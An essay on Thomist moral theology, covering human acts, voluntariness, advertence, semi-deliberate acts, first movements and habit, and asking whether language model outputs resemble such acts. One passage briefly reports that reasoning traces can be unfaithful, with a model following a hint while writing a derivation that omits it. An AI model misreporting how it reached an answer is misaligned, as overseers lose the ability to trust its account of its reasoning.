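# Semi-deliberate and automatic acts in Thomist moral theology, and whether AI outputs resemble them

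## Human acts, acts of a man, and how a language model writes

Thomist moral theology is the Catholic tradition of judging human conduct with the concepts of Thomas Aquinas (c. 1225–1274), a Dominican friar whose *Summa Theologiae* became its central text. Part of this work is deciding which of the things people do are open to moral judgment. People choose much of what they do, but they also fidget, flinch, hum and say things when half asleep. Aquinas sorted these cases, and later theologians sorted them more finely in manuals, which were textbooks for priests and seminarians, because a priest hearing confessions had to know how far a penitent was to blame.

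A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, raises the question in a new setting. It answers in fluent prose, which a person ordinarily chooses to utter, but it is much less clear whether anything in the program chose the words. Aquinas and the manualists wrote about human beings, with side remarks on animals, arrows and stones, so any answer in their terms has to start from their definitions and extend them to language models.

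### The man who strokes his beard

The *Summa* is divided into questions, and each question into articles. An article opens with objections to Aquinas's view, then gives his own argument, then answers each objection. Aquinas distinguishes acts that count morally from acts that do not at the start of the First Part of the Second Part (usually cited as I-II), in the question on *Man's Ultimate End*. In Article 1, he asks whether a man acts for the sake of an end, meaning a goal or purpose.

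Aquinas argues that only actions that belong to a man as a man are properly called human. Man differs from other animals in being master of his own acts through his reason and will, so properly human acts are those that proceed from a deliberate will. Anything else a man does is an "act of a man", which does not belong to him as a rational being. Because the will always has some good or end as its object, every properly human act is for an end.

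The third objection is the one relevant to automatic behavior. The objector says that a man seems to act for an end when he deliberates, but that he does many things without deliberating, and some without thinking about them at all, as when he moves a hand or foot or strokes his beard while his mind is on something else. So he does not do everything for an end. Aquinas accepts this description but denies that it refutes his thesis, because such movements do not come from the deliberation of reason and so are not properly human acts. He says they have "a sort of imagined end", but not one that reason has fixed beforehand.

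The "imagined end" (*finem imaginatum*) is more likely an end that the imagination supplies than an "imaginary" one. The older translation printed beside the Latin on aquinas.cc uses "imaginary", as if there were no end at all. But when Aquinas returns to the beard in question 18, he says that the stroke proceeds from an act of the imagination, which in his psychology is a sense power that keeps images of things perceived and that animals also have. A man reading a letter feels an itch on his chin, and some image of relief is enough to move his hand to the right spot. His reason does not direct the movement, and he never asks himself whether to scratch or whether it would be rude in the company he is in.

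In Article 2, Aquinas generalizes the point to everything that acts, which he holds must tend toward some definite result, since otherwise it would not do one thing rather than another. But an arrow tends toward the target because the archer directs it there, whereas a man directs himself. Animals come in between, because they perceive what they are after but cannot order anything toward an end, and nature leads them to it. Reaching a result is therefore poor evidence that something directed itself there. A chatbot's reply may likewise suit the question exactly without the program having directed itself to that result, and someone who wants to show that it did will need a further argument.

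The fact that a language model's output is language does little to show that it is a human act. In his reply to the second objection, Aquinas distinguishes acts that the will performs itself, such as willing, from acts that it commands other powers to perform, such as walking and speaking. Speech is a human act when the will commands it, but it can also occur without that command. *Moral Theology* (McHugh and Callan, 1958), a manual by two Dominicans, gives the example of a delirious patient who does not will the language he uses, because his mind is confused and he does not understand what he is saying. Such a patient might still speak in grammatical sentences.

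McHugh and Callan also exclude from human acts those that the mind does not control, including the acts of infants, of people who are unconscious or delirious, and of people under hypnosis. They exclude others because the will does not control them, even though the person knows about them, such as the circulation of the blood, convulsions, and movements that somebody else forces. Prümmer, Shelton and Nolan (1957), in *Handbook of Moral Theology*, add the first movements, such as a flash of anger at an insult, which arise before reason can judge them. In *Ethics*, a class manual in moral philosophy, Glenn reduces the division to two tests. An act that a human being performs without advertence, or without exercising free choice, is only an act of man.

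### Voluntary acts, perfect and imperfect

In this literature, "voluntary" is broader than "deliberate". The definition comes from question 6, and New Advent's *The voluntary and the involuntary* gives it in the older English translation. An act is voluntary when its principle, or source, lies within the agent and the agent has some knowledge of the end. Aquinas illustrates this with a stone. When someone throws it upward, the source of its movement is outside it. A falling stone meets the first condition, because in the physics of his day a stone has its own tendency downward, but it has no knowledge of where it is going, so something else has fixed its end. A woman who feels cold and gets up to shut the window meets both conditions.

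The inner source of a voluntary act does not have to be its first cause. Aquinas agrees with an objector that human acts always begin with something outside, such as an attractive object. A lion starts to move because it sees a stag coming, but the movement is still its own, since an inner principle may itself have an outer cause. Aquinas says the same even of God's action on the human will. So the fact that a user's question started a program, or that engineers built it, does not by itself show that its output is involuntary. The output would be involuntary only if the program lacked an inclination of its own or knowledge of the end.

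Article 2 then distinguishes two degrees of that knowledge. Perfect knowledge of an end means apprehending the thing, knowing it *as* an end, and knowing how the means relate to it. An agent with this knowledge can deliberate and then pursue the end or leave it alone, and Aquinas calls the result the perfect voluntary. Imperfect knowledge means only apprehending the thing. The agent perceives it and moves toward it at once, which is the imperfect voluntary, and animals are capable of this. For example, a dog smells its food and goes to the bowl, while its owner, also hungry at noon, remembers a large dinner at six and decides to wait.

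The owner has a mastery over their own acts that the dog lacks. Aquinas says that a deliberating reason is open to opposite courses, so the will can incline to either. Praise and blame apply only to perfectly voluntary acts. The manuals call only these acts imputable, meaning that one can rightly attribute them to the agent as merit or fault.

Aquinas does not connect his passage on absent-minded beard-stroking with his passage on the imperfect voluntary, but the two descriptions look a good deal alike. In the beard-stroker, an end present to the imagination leads immediately to movement, without deliberation, and one could argue that he is acting, for that moment, as an animal acts. McHugh and Callan would not accept this. They require a conscious purpose for any voluntary act, and they name absent-minded beard-stroking as an act that is not voluntary. Nobody blames the man on either account,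 but the difference could matter a good deal for a language model. On the first reading, an automatic act still requires an agent that apprehends something and wants it, while on the second it may require much less.

The vocabulary can also mislead, because "imperfectly voluntary" has two senses. McHugh and Callan use it for a defective human act, one done with only partial deliberation and consent, as by an adult who is half awake. Aquinas's "imperfect voluntary" describes how a healthy dog normally acts. The term "semi-deliberate act" follows the manualists' sense and means an act done with only partial advertence or partial consent.

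### Deliberation, advertence and consent

Deliberation, which Aquinas calls counsel (*consilium*), is reason's inquiry into what to do for the sake of an end. In the question on *Deliberating or Taking Counsel, Which Precedes Choosing*, he argues that it is needed because actions deal with particular, changeable circumstances, and reason does not reach a judgment about such uncertain matters without inquiring first. *Treatise on Action*, a set of university course notes on these questions, gives the order of steps in a complete human act, which an ordinary decision can illustrate. A man would like to see his sister in another city (willing an end) and resolves to go this weekend (intention). He considers the train, the bus and a neighbor's car (deliberation). He finds both the train and the car acceptable (consent). He judges the train better, because borrowing the car would leave the neighbor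 stranded on Saturday (judgment), and settles on it (choice). Then he tells himself to book a ticket and does so (command and use).

Two features of deliberation, the middle step, will matter when we discuss machines that write out their reasoning. First, deliberation concerns means and takes the end for granted. While comparing trains and buses, the man does not ask whether to see his sister, although he might ask that in another inquiry where the visit is a means, say to mending a quarrel. Second, deliberation works backward from the future end he intends until it reaches something he can do now.

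Aquinas does not think that every reasonable act needs this inquiry. Nobody deliberates about trivial things, or about things whose method is already fixed, such as how to form letters when writing. Question 1 seems to conflict with this, since it traces human acts to the deliberation of reason. Aquinas answers that choice presupposes the judgment in which deliberation ends, so inquiry can be omitted where the judgment is plain without it. In *Human Acts*, the Dominican theologian Réginald Garrigou-Lagrange also allows that an act can be free and meritorious without step-by-step deliberation when the person consents to follow a divine inspiration. So speed alone does not make an act an act of a man. A person who immediately says "no" when a friend proposes a theft has performed a creditable human act. An act is human when reason has judged and the will could have chosen otherwise. Hunnefeld's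 *Deliberation and Morality* ties imputability to this condition, holding that the act is the man's own because he has made it so through deliberation.

Advertence is the mind's notice of what one is doing and of its moral quality. Nealy, in *Advertence*, gives the example of the old Catholic rule against eating meat on Fridays. A man who knows the rule may eat meat on a Friday because it does not occur to him that it is Friday, so he fails to use his knowledge when he acts. Advertence comes in degrees, and Nealy says its absence affects responsibility the way ignorance does.

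Inattention does not always excuse a person. McHugh and Callan imagine a man, Caius, so absent-minded that he sometimes has his hair cut and leaves without paying. If concentration or distraction caused the lapse and he did not want it, the lapse is involuntary. If he knows about his inattention and cultivates it, or makes no effort to be more careful, the lapse is voluntary. Theologians call such a lapse voluntary in its cause, because the person did not choose the lapse itself but is responsible for the earlier choice or neglect that led to it.

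In the narrow sense, which appears in the train example, consent is the will's agreement to several means as suitable, before it chooses one. In the wider sense used in discussions of sin, consent is the will's acceptance of an act or of the pleasure in it. If a colleague begins a cruel story about a mutual acquaintance, the listener consents by noticing that the story is cruel and then asking for the rest. Merely hearing the opening or feeling briefly amused is not consent. Prümmer and colleagues require both full advertence and full consent for a mortal sin, the gravest kind. They presume full consent wherever there is full advertence and no outside force, so the judgment depends mostly on what the person noticed.

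### Why a deliberate act is always good or bad

In the question *Of The Good And Evil Of Human Acts, In General*, Aquinas first grants that some kinds of act are morally indifferent. Picking up a straw from the ground or walking in the fields, considered as a kind of act, neither agrees nor conflicts with reason. Medieval theologians had disagreed sharply about how many acts are indifferent. According to *Indifferent Acts*, Peter Abelard held that every human act is indifferent in itself and that only the agent's intention makes it good or sinful, a position that the Council of Sens condemned. Aquinas takes a middle course, holding that theft is bad in kind, almsgiving is good in kind, and walking is neither.

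Article 9 concerns the individual act, such as a walk taken by a particular person on a particular afternoon. Aquinas argues that no individual act that comes from deliberate reason is morally indifferent. Every individual act has circumstances, including at least the agent's intention. Because reason's role is to direct things to their proper end, a deliberate act accords with reason and is good if it is directed to such an end. If it is not, it conflicts with reason by that fact alone and is bad.

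This is less severe than it may sound, because Aquinas says in reply to an objection that eating or resting to keep the body in good order shares in the good of virtue, provided the person directs the body itself to that good. So an ordinary lunch can be a good act without any pious thought during the meal. The view is more demanding about speech. The argument "on the contrary" draws on Gregory the Great, who defines an idle word as one that lacks any useful purpose or just need. Such a word is bad, because Christ warns in Matthew's Gospel that people will answer for their idle words. A word with a good purpose is good, so every word is either good or bad.

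The exception is an act that proceeds from the imagination and not from deliberate reason, as when a man strokes his beard or moves a hand or foot. Such an act is not properly moral or human, and it is indifferent "as standing apart from the genus of moral actions". This is a different sense of "indifferent": a walk considered in the abstract is indifferent because it could become good or bad once somebody takes it for a reason, whereas stroking a beard absent-mindedly is indifferent because it is not the kind of act that can be morally good or bad. An absent-minded gesture can still do damage, such as knocking over a lamp and starting a fire, but whether anyone is at fault depends on something other than the gesture, such as an earlier decision to leave the lamp at the table's edge. A word muttered absent-mindedly would seem to be indifferent in the same way, despite what Gregory says about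 idle words.

Thomists and Scotists, the followers of John Duns Scotus (d. 1308), agree about acts done without deliberation, such as absently stroking one's beard. They disagree about deliberate acts such as eating, drinking and recreation when the person does not refer them to a positively good end. According to New Advent's article on the subject, Thomists count these acts as good if they stay within the measure of reason, while Scotists count them as indifferent.

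### How a language model produces text

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, its parameters. It works on tokens, which are words, fragments of words and punctuation marks. Its input is a sequence of tokens, such as a user's question, and its output is a score for every token in its vocabulary, which usually has tens of thousands of entries or more. A standard formula converts the scores into probabilities for which token comes next:

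p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

Here z(i) is the score of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T, the "temperature", is a setting the operator picks. If only two tokens were possible, with scores of 2 and 1, a temperature of 1 would give them probabilities of about 73% and 27%, and a temperature of 0.5 would give them about 88% and 12%.

A simple routine then selects one token, either the most likely one or a random draw weighted by the probabilities, and adds it to the end of the sequence. The model runs again on the longer sequence to get probabilities for the next token. This repeats until the routine selects a special token that marks the end of the reply. A reply of three hundred words takes roughly four hundred passes. No separate step drafts or approves the whole reply before the first word appears, although the computation in a single pass can carry information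 about later words.

In training, developers first run the model over an enormous body of text and gradually adjust the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. They then train it further on examples of good replies and on ratings of its own replies by people or other models, which turns a general text predictor into a system that answers questions politely. The parameters no longer change in ordinary use, so within a conversation only the text so far differs from one pass to the next.

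When the model goes straight from the question to the reply, the output is a direct answer. Many recent models first produce a reasoning trace, which is intermediate text that may restate the problem, try an approach, find an error and start over. The trace is often much longer than the answer. The model generates it in the same loop, one token at a time, and later passes take it as part of their input. For example, a model that answers 17 × 24 directly has to reach 408 in the few passes that produce the number. With a trace, it can first write that 17 × 20 is 340, that 17 × 4 is 68 and that the two add up to 408, so the number is already in the text when it writes the answer.

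A trace of this kind reads like a record of how the model arrived at its answer, but it is sometimes a poor one. Researchers use the word faithfulness for how accurately a trace reports what produced the answer. If a prompt contains a hint that gives away the solution, a model will sometimes follow the hint but write a derivation that never mentions it.

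## Sudden movements and semi-deliberate acts

The division between human acts and acts of a man settles easy cases, such as a planned journey or a convulsion. It is less helpful with many of the things people reproach themselves for. A man hears that a rival has lost his job and is glad before he has thought about it. A woman who is half asleep swears at the child who wakes her. Neither decided to react that way, but the reactions are not quite as automatic as the circulation of the blood, and a penitent might reasonably wonder whether to confess them. Aquinas thinks such acts can be sins, though only light ones, because they are only imperfectly the person's own. The manualists used a scale of three grades, and most later theologians disagreed with Aquinas about the lowest.

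Catholic theology calls light sins venial and grave ones mortal. In question 88, *Of Venial And Mortal Sin*, Aquinas compares them to illnesses. Just as a fatal disease destroys what keeps the body alive, a mortal sin destroys the person's direction toward God as the last end, which the person cannot restore from within. A venial sin disorders something less important and leaves that direction intact. Some sins, such as an idle word or excessive laughter, are venial in kind and usually remain venial even if the person deliberates beforehand. Others, such as blasphemy, are mortal in kind but can be venial when the person does not deliberate about the act.

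### Desires that arrive before reason

In question 74, *Of The Subject Of Sin*, Aquinas asks in which powers of the soul sin can occur. Article 3 concerns sensuality, or the sense appetite, the power of desire and aversion that responds to what the senses and the imagination present. Aquinas considers three strong objections to the view that sin can occur there. Human beings share this power with animals, and nobody blames an animal for its appetites. Augustine held that no one sins in what he cannot avoid, and no one can avoid having disordered desires, meaning desires out of line with reason. Aristotle remarked that only what we do with deliberation seems to be our own doing, which would exclude desires that arise without it.

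Aquinas answers that sin can occur in any power whose act can be both voluntary and disordered, including powers that the will commands or restrains. Following Aristotle, he compares the limbs to slaves, who only carry out orders, and the inner appetites to free subjects, who take orders but also act on their own account. A desire for a purse can arise without the will's command, unlike the hand's reaching for it, and the will can then check the desire or let it continue. This also answers the objection about animals, because the human sense appetite is by nature able to obey reason, which animals lack. In the question on *Sensuality* in his earlier *On Truth*, Aquinas asks whether sensuality obeys reason, and in the next article he asks whether there can be sin in it.

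In reply to Augustine's principle, Aquinas says that a person can check any individual disordered movement, for instance by turning to other thoughts, provided he senses it coming, but cannot check all of them. He gives the example of a man who escapes sexual thoughts by turning his mind to science, only for a movement of vainglory to arise. For a movement to count as a voluntary sin, he says, it is enough that the man could have avoided that one. This does not imply that he could have avoided them all, just as a careful typist can avoid any given misprint but will still leave a few in a long book.

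Aquinas concedes most of Aristotle's point. When a man acts without the deliberation of reason, the act is not perfectly his own, because the principal part of him has no share in it. Such a movement is not perfectly a human act, so it cannot be a complete act of virtue or of sin. It is only "something imperfect of that kind", which in the case of sin means a venial sin. In Article 4 he adds that mortal sin can never arise from the sense appetite alone, because mortal sin is a disorder about the last end, and only reason can direct anything to an end.

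The limit applies to credit as well as blame. McHugh and Callan say that alms given on a sentimental impulse have less goodness than alms given out of charity after serious thought. They explain that passion clouds the mind and makes an act less voluntary when it comes before reason's judgment. Passion that follows the judgment has the opposite effect, so someone who decides to help and then feels warmly about it does something better than someone who helps coldly.

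Aquinas counts a flash of greed as a sin but puts stroking one's beard outside morality, though both come from the imagination without deliberation. He does not discuss this difficulty in this article. One way to reconcile the two judgments is to look at what reason ought to have done. McHugh and Callan explain his view of disordered desires by saying that reason can and ought to control them, so failing to do so is a kind of omission. Reason has no comparable duty to stop a man from stroking his beard. If this is right, whether an undeliberate event has any moral character depends partly on what the person was supposed to be watching for.

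### Sudden thoughts and sudden anger

Reason can also act without deliberation. In article 10 of question 74, Aquinas considers the higher reason, which is reason as it consults God's eternal law. The lower reason judges by what people know of created things. An objector argues that reason is a deliberative power, so all its acts involve deliberation, and a disordered act of the higher reason is therefore always a mortal sin. Aquinas replies that reason also has acts of simple intuition, in which it grasps something at once. Deliberation has to start from such acts, just as an argument has to start from propositions.

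His example is a believer who thinks about the resurrection of the dead. It suddenly strikes the man as naturally impossible, and he rejects it before he has had time to consider that God has revealed it. Unbelief is a mortal sin in kind, but this sudden movement is venial. If he then considers the matter and still rejects it, the sin is mortal. His first reaction was a judgment that he could have stated in a clear sentence, so an articulate thought can be as undeliberate as a pang of greed.

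In article 6 of question 88, Aquinas explains that an act of a grave kind can become light "by a kind of subtraction", when it lacks deliberate reason. Deliberate reason gives a moral act its species, or kind, so taking it away destroys the species. The believer's sudden doubt is therefore an incomplete act rather than a small act of heresy, because it has the subject matter of heresy but lacks deliberate reason. Adding something trivial to a grave act does not make it light, and a man who commits fornication in order to have something to gossip about has made his sin worse.

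Anger works in the same way. Anger that aims at a grave harm such as murder is mortal in kind, but it is venial while it is only a sudden movement of the sense appetite. When it lasts, it "returns to its generic nature, through the consent of reason". The length of time itself does not matter, as Aquinas makes explicit about *delectatio morosa*, or lingering over a forbidden pleasure. Although *morosa* suggests delay (*mora*), he says the fault lies in reason's dwelling on the pleasure when it should have driven it away.

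Time still matters indirectly, because deliberation takes time. An objector in article 7 of question 74 notes that a man can move his hand or foot without thinking, and asks whether the lower reason might likewise consent to a sin without the higher reason. Aquinas answers that the imagination is sudden and can cause an act before reason has time to deliberate. But if the lower reason has had time to weigh the act, so has the higher reason, and if the higher reason fails to stop it, the person is rightly held to account. A clerk who works out how much money he could take from the till without anyone missing it cannot excuse himself by saying he never considered whether it was right. Aquinas says that a mind that does not think of God's law in such a case neglects it by omission.

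Later consent does not change the moral character of what came before it. In article 4 of question 88, Aquinas denies that a single act can be venial at first and mortal later. He argues that a moral act consists mainly in an act of the will, so when the will changes there is a new act, even if nothing has visibly been interrupted. The man who was glad about his rival's misfortune may notice his gladness, see that it is spiteful and choose to enjoy it. An observer would see one continuous mood, but morally his consent is a new act, and the stirring that preceded reason remains what it was.

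### The manualists' three grades

The manualists arranged these cases under three Latin names. In Prümmer's *Vademecum Theologiae Moralis* (1941), the Latin original of the *Handbook*, the lowest grade is the *actus primo-primi* ("first-first acts"). These are first movements, which he does not count as human acts. The *secundo-primi* ("second-first") are the semi-deliberate acts. They are done with partial advertence, and he counts them as imperfect human acts. The *secundo-secundi* ("second-second") are perfect human acts.

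A single quarrel can contain all three kinds of act. A customer insults a shopkeeper, and the shopkeeper feels a rush of anger before he can think, which is a *primo-primi* act. He then shouts a curse that wishes serious harm on the customer. McHugh and Callan give this as a case of partial consent, in which excitement makes an otherwise mortal sin venial. The next morning, when he is calm, he writes to the customer's employer with an invented story. This act is fully deliberate because he knows what he is doing and could do otherwise.

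Prümmer's longer textbook, *Manuale Theologiæ Moralis*, gives examples that isolate the effect of imperfect deliberation. A theft can be venial just because the sum is small, but Prümmer classifies blasphemy and lust as sins whose matter is always grave, so every fully voluntary instance is a grave sin. Yet he says that semi-deliberate lustful thoughts and *secundo-primi* acts of blasphemy are venial. Since their matter is still grave, only the lack of full advertence or full consent can explain why they are venial.

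McHugh and Callan define partial advertence as impeded attention, as when a person is partly awake or distracted. Full advertence may last only a moment, and it need not continue while the person carries out the act. The person does not have to reflect on his own awareness or understand exactly what makes the act wrong. A man who robs a church and senses that this is worse than ordinary theft, without being able to say why, has noticed enough to be guilty of sacrilege. Even someone who only suspects that an act is mortally sinful, and does it anyway, has sufficient advertence for grave guilt.

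A person can think for a long time without full advertence. McHugh and Callan mention people who plan revenge carefully before they reflect on its immorality. If these people are not to blame for overlooking the moral question, their sin is not mortal. Aquinas seems stricter, since he treats failing to consult the higher law during deliberation as a culpable omission. The difference may be small, because McHugh and Callan excuse only those who are not responsible for their inadvertence. Still, they allow that someone can reason at length about what to do without adverting to its morality, a case that Aquinas's argument about time makes hard to find.

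Prümmer also recognizes what he calls virtual advertence. A person has it when he does not fully attend to an act but could and morally should have, and an earlier attention and intention still influence the act. Prümmer admits that this is physically inadvertence, but he thinks it sufficient for at least a venial sin. Advertence in this sense depends partly on what the person ought to have noticed, not only on what was passing through his mind.

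### Signs of partial advertence and consent

A confessor cannot directly observe whether advertence and consent were full, and the penitent may not be sure either, so McHugh and Callan list signs. Advertence was probably not full if the person can scarcely recall what happened, or if he is unsure shortly afterward what his state of mind was. Several signs suggest that consent was not full. Before the sin, the person had a tender conscience and a habitual horror of grave sin. At the time, he recoiled from the suggestion as soon as he fully perceived it, was saddened by it, or held back from an outward act that he could easily have performed. Afterward, he was conscientious and yet doubted whether he had consented.

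Prümmer and colleagues give five situations in which advertence and consent are imperfect. The person may have been half asleep or half drunk, he may have been in a pathological state such as hysteria or a phobia, or a sudden and violent surge of passion may have left him without full possession of himself. The other two situations look more like evidence than causes. In one, the penitent can truthfully and certainly say that he would never have acted that way if he had thought about it seriously beforehand. In the other, the temptation immediately distressed him because he has a devout conscience.

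Most of these signs concern the person rather than the act. A stranger who heard only the curse could not tell whether the speaker was half asleep, drunk or composed. He would need to know what the speaker is usually like, whether the speaker flinched, and what the speaker remembers. This evidence is also unreliable. People forget things they did on purpose, they have a strong motive to believe they would never have done it had they thought, and good character is ambiguous evidence, since sudden acts can also reveal a person's settled character. The manualists acknowledge these difficulties. Prümmer and colleagues tell a confessor who cannot reach a conclusion after prudent inquiry to leave the matter to God's judgment and warn the penitent about future dangers.

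### Whether first movements are sins at all

Aquinas and the later manualists agree that semi-deliberate acts of a grave kind are venial sins. They disagree about the first movements, which precede reason's judgment. *The First Movements of the Sensitive Appetite* (Dugandzic 2016) traces the medieval controversy to Peter Lombard (d. 1160), whose *Sentences* became the standard theology textbook. Lombard was interpreting a passage in which Augustine compares temptation to the story of Eden, with the lower reason as Eve and the higher reason as Adam. For Augustine, it is a lesser sin if the lower reason delights in the thought of the forbidden thing, and a severe one if the higher reason consents to doing it. Lombard added that there is already a very light venial sin when the enticement remains in the senses. Dugandzic points out that this claim is not in Augustine's passage.

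Hugh of St-Cher and Roland of Cremona, two thirteenth-century Dominicans, rejected Lombard's addition, arguing that a movement without consent is not voluntary and so cannot be a sin. Others, including Aquinas's teacher Albert the Great, upheld it. In *Whether First Motions Are Sins*, Henry of Ghent, who taught in Paris soon after Aquinas's death, still had to set Lombard's statement that temptation from the flesh is not without sin beside Augustine's claim that sin must be voluntary.

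Others looked for a middle way and distinguished "first first" from "second first" movements, but on different grounds. Simon of Tournai separated the stages of a temptation. A person who feels a titillation without taking pleasure in it is not guilty, but he sins venially if he fails to restrain it and it begins to please him. William of Auxerre looked instead at the source of the desire. Hunger arises from the body whether or not the person wills it, and is blameless. But when a glutton who is already full grieves over one more good morsel, something beyond bodily need moves him. William held him responsible because he could have avoided the desire if he had been thinking about God and repenting of his sins.

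Aquinas took up the distinction in *On Evil*, a collection of disputed questions that he probably prepared for publication in the early to mid-1270s. Question 7, article 6 deals with whether venial sin can belong to the sense appetite. In a reply that Dugandzic translates in full, Aquinas says that the appetite can be moved by a bodily disposition or by an apprehension, something a person perceives or imagines. Reason has no control over the bodily disposition, so a movement that comes from it is not a sin. Reason has some control over apprehension, since it can direct thought elsewhere, so a disordered movement from an apprehension is a sin. He then repeats the argument of question 74 that reason can avoid any one of these movements but not all of them.

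Dugandzic argues persuasively that Aquinas follows William and not Simon, because Aquinas's test is where the movement came from, and he does not mention an initial stage to which the person might refuse consent. Dugandzic's account of the apprehension involved is less convincing. At one point he describes it as rational, a judgment that something is good for a further purpose. But a movement that forestalls reason can hardly depend on reason first working out a purpose. His other explanation fits better: the imagination and the other inner senses are partly under reason's command, so reason has some control over the desires they provoke, even when it has not yet exercised that control.

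After the Council of Trent (1545–1563), opinion moved the other way. According to McHugh and Callan, most theologians since then have held that disordered movements of passion that precede the advertence of reason are not sins. The council had declared that the Church never understood the *fomes peccati*, the "tinder" of disordered desire that remains after baptism, to be truly a sin in the baptized, and that St. Paul calls it sin because it comes from sin and inclines to sin. Some authors inferred that Catholics must believe first movements in the baptized to be sinless. Others extended the point to the unbaptized, because the Church had also condemned two propositions of Michael Baius, a sixteenth-century theologian at Louvain, which held that evil desires are forbidden, and are true disobedience, even when a person suffers them unwillingly.

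McHugh and Callan defend Aquinas against both arguments. They argue that the council meant the tinder as a standing disposition, whereas Aquinas meant particular acts that arise from it. They also argue that the desires in Baius's propositions are involuntary, whereas Aquinas thinks first movements are indirectly voluntary, because reason could and should have prevented them. This defense shows that the condemnations did not rule out his view, but it does not show that the view is true.

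The disagreement is partly about words. The manualists apply *primo-primi* to whatever precedes all deliberation and consent, while Aquinas uses the term only for movements that arise from the state of the body. The shopkeeper's rush of anger is therefore a blameless *primo-primi* act for Prümmer. For Aquinas, the anger comes from an apprehension, because the shopkeeper heard the remark and took it as an insult, so it is a venial sin if it is disordered. Hunger on an empty stomach is blameless on both accounts.

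But the verdicts on the anger do differ, and the difference depends on what it means to be able to avoid something. Aquinas says that a man can check individual movements if he senses them coming. He does not sense a surprise movement coming, so he could have avoided it only in the sense that he might have been thinking about something else, as William said of the man who could have been repenting. Later theologians would not blame anyone for a movement that reason had not yet noticed. Their requirement is easier to defend as a condition for guilt, but Aquinas's view makes better sense of the discomfort that the man feels about his gladness at a rival's ruin. He does not think of the feeling as something that merely happened to him, like a cramp, and he may resolve to become someone who does not feel it.

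### Acts that fall short

Whichever side is right about first movements, Aquinas and the manualists both describe the semi-deliberate act by what it lacks. Aquinas says that mortal sin is sin in the full sense, and that venial sin is sin in an imperfect sense, by reference to mortal sin. The two therefore do not share the idea of sin equally, as species of one genus would. An act that is venial because it was sudden lacks the deliberation that an act of its kind would ordinarily have, and only an agent capable of deliberation can lack it in this way.

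Aquinas's treatment of people who cannot deliberate confirms this. Someone whose madness excuses him from sin altogether commits neither mortal nor venial sin. In question 89, *Of Venial Sin In Itself*, Aquinas argues that if the lack of reason excuses a child from mortal sin, it excuses him all the more from venial sin, and that when he reaches the use of reason he becomes capable of both. So there is no early stage of life in which everything a child does is semi-deliberate.

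The category also does not apply to human beings before the Fall or to angels. Aquinas argues that human beings before the Fall could not have sinned venially without first sinning mortally. As long as their reason was subject to God, their lower powers were perfectly subject to reason, so no desire could get ahead of it. Angels cannot sin venially either, because they do not reason step by step from principles to conclusions or from ends to means. They see the means in the end, so they cannot go wrong about one without going wrong about the other.

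A semi-deliberate act therefore requires an agent who can deliberate and whose deliberation can arrive late or incomplete. Adult human beings meet this condition, but animals, infants and angels do not. To establish that a language model's answer is semi-deliberate, one would have to show that the model is capable of full deliberation and that the answer fell short of it. Observing that the model answered quickly, or without visible reasoning, is not enough. If the model lacks that capacity, its answer would be more like the act of an animal or an infant, which does not fall short of any deliberation the agent is capable of.

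## Acts done from habit, from skill or without attention

A semi-deliberate act gets less thought than its agent could have given it, but many acts done without reflection are not deficient. An experienced nurse can bandage a wound while chatting to the patient, and do it better than a student who thinks about every turn. If a human act required close attention and step-by-step reasoning, her work would become less human as she became more skilled. Aquinas avoids this conclusion by tracing the reason in such acts to what the person has already learned or decided.

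### The scribe and his letters

Aquinas's example of skill is a writer, who does not take counsel about how to form his letters because his art has already settled it.

In question 14, *Counsel, which precedes choice*, Aquinas mentions medicine and commerce as arts that rely on conjecture, so even skilled practitioners have to deliberate. A physician of his time might open a vein as easily as a scribe forms a letter, but he would still have to deliberate about whether to bleed this patient. Skill removes the need for deliberation only on questions it has already settled, so the same person may act without deliberating and need to deliberate a minute later.

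Aquinas says that in evident matters reason "makes no inquiry, but judges at once". In article 6 he adds that every inquiry begins from things nobody inquires into, such as the perception that this is bread or iron, or the general truth that people cannot live without suitable food. Someone who also deliberated about these would never act.

The scribe and the man who strokes his beard both move a hand without thinking about the movement. But the scribe wants a copy of the psalm, has judged that writing these letters will produce it, and could stop or change to another script. The other man's reason has set no purpose for his movement. If interrupted, the scribe can say at once what he is doing and why, while the other man may be surprised to find his hand at his chin. Since both may be giving equally little thought to their hands, the amount of thought at that moment cannot be what makes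 only the scribe's act human.

### Habit as something a person uses

The scribe's skill is an example of what Aquinas calls a *habitus*. The usual translation, "habit", is misleading because in ordinary English a habit is often something a person does without meaning to, such as biting one's nails. In question 49, *Habits in general, as to their substance*, Aquinas derives the Latin word from *habere*, "to have". Following Aristotle, he defines a habit as a lasting quality that disposes its owner well or badly. Health, knowledge of geometry and the virtue of justice are all habits in this sense. A student who has half learned a science and will soon forget it has only a disposition toward the habit.

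In article 3, Aquinas quotes Averroes, the twelfth-century commentator on Aristotle, who defines a habit as "that whereby we act when we will". A woman who knows French still knows it when she is asleep or speaking English. When a tourist asks her for directions in French, she can answer in French without preparation or decide to answer in English. Aquinas calls the habit a "first act" and its exercise a "second act". She acquired the first act by learning French, and only her will takes her from the first to the second.

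Aquinas argues in Article 4 that human powers need habits. They are open to many objects and can act well or badly, so something has to dispose them toward one course. Natural forces do not need habits, because each is fixed to one way of operating. Fire, for example, needs no further quality to help it heat rather than cool. On this view, an agent needs habits for the same reason that it can deliberate, which is that its nature does not settle what it will do.

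People acquire most of their habits through their own acts. In question 51, *Of The Cause Of Habits, As To Their Formation*, Aquinas says that this can happen only in an agent that is partly active and partly passive. Fire is purely active when it heats something, so it cannot become accustomed to heating. In a human being, reason presents something as good and moves the appetite toward it, so each such act affects the appetite a little, and repeated acts form a stable quality in it. One act is not enough to form a virtue, just as fire cannot ignite fuel instantly because it must first drive out the contrary qualities. A man who gives generously once has judged correctly about that occasion, but his desires still pull him in many other directions. A habit of knowledge can form faster, because a single conclusive proof may convince the intellect permanently, whereas a probable argument has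 to be repeated.

An acquired habit is therefore partly the result of earlier judgments. When an honest woman immediately gives a truthful answer to an awkward question, she does so partly because she has considered lying on earlier occasions and decided against it.

Aquinas thinks that some habits begin differently. God gives, or infuses, some directly, partly because human beings have a supernatural end for which habits formed by natural acts could not prepare them. God can also produce directly what study would have produced, as when he gave the apostles knowledge of languages. Acts done from an infused habit strengthen it and do not create a second, acquired one. Other habits have a natural beginning. Once people know what a whole and a part are, they see immediately that the whole is greater, and some people have a bodily temperament that makes them meek or chaste. So it does not seem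 to matter much whether a person built the habit, provided that it is now theirs to use. An apostle with a miraculous command of Greek would choose when to speak it, just as someone who had studied it for years would.

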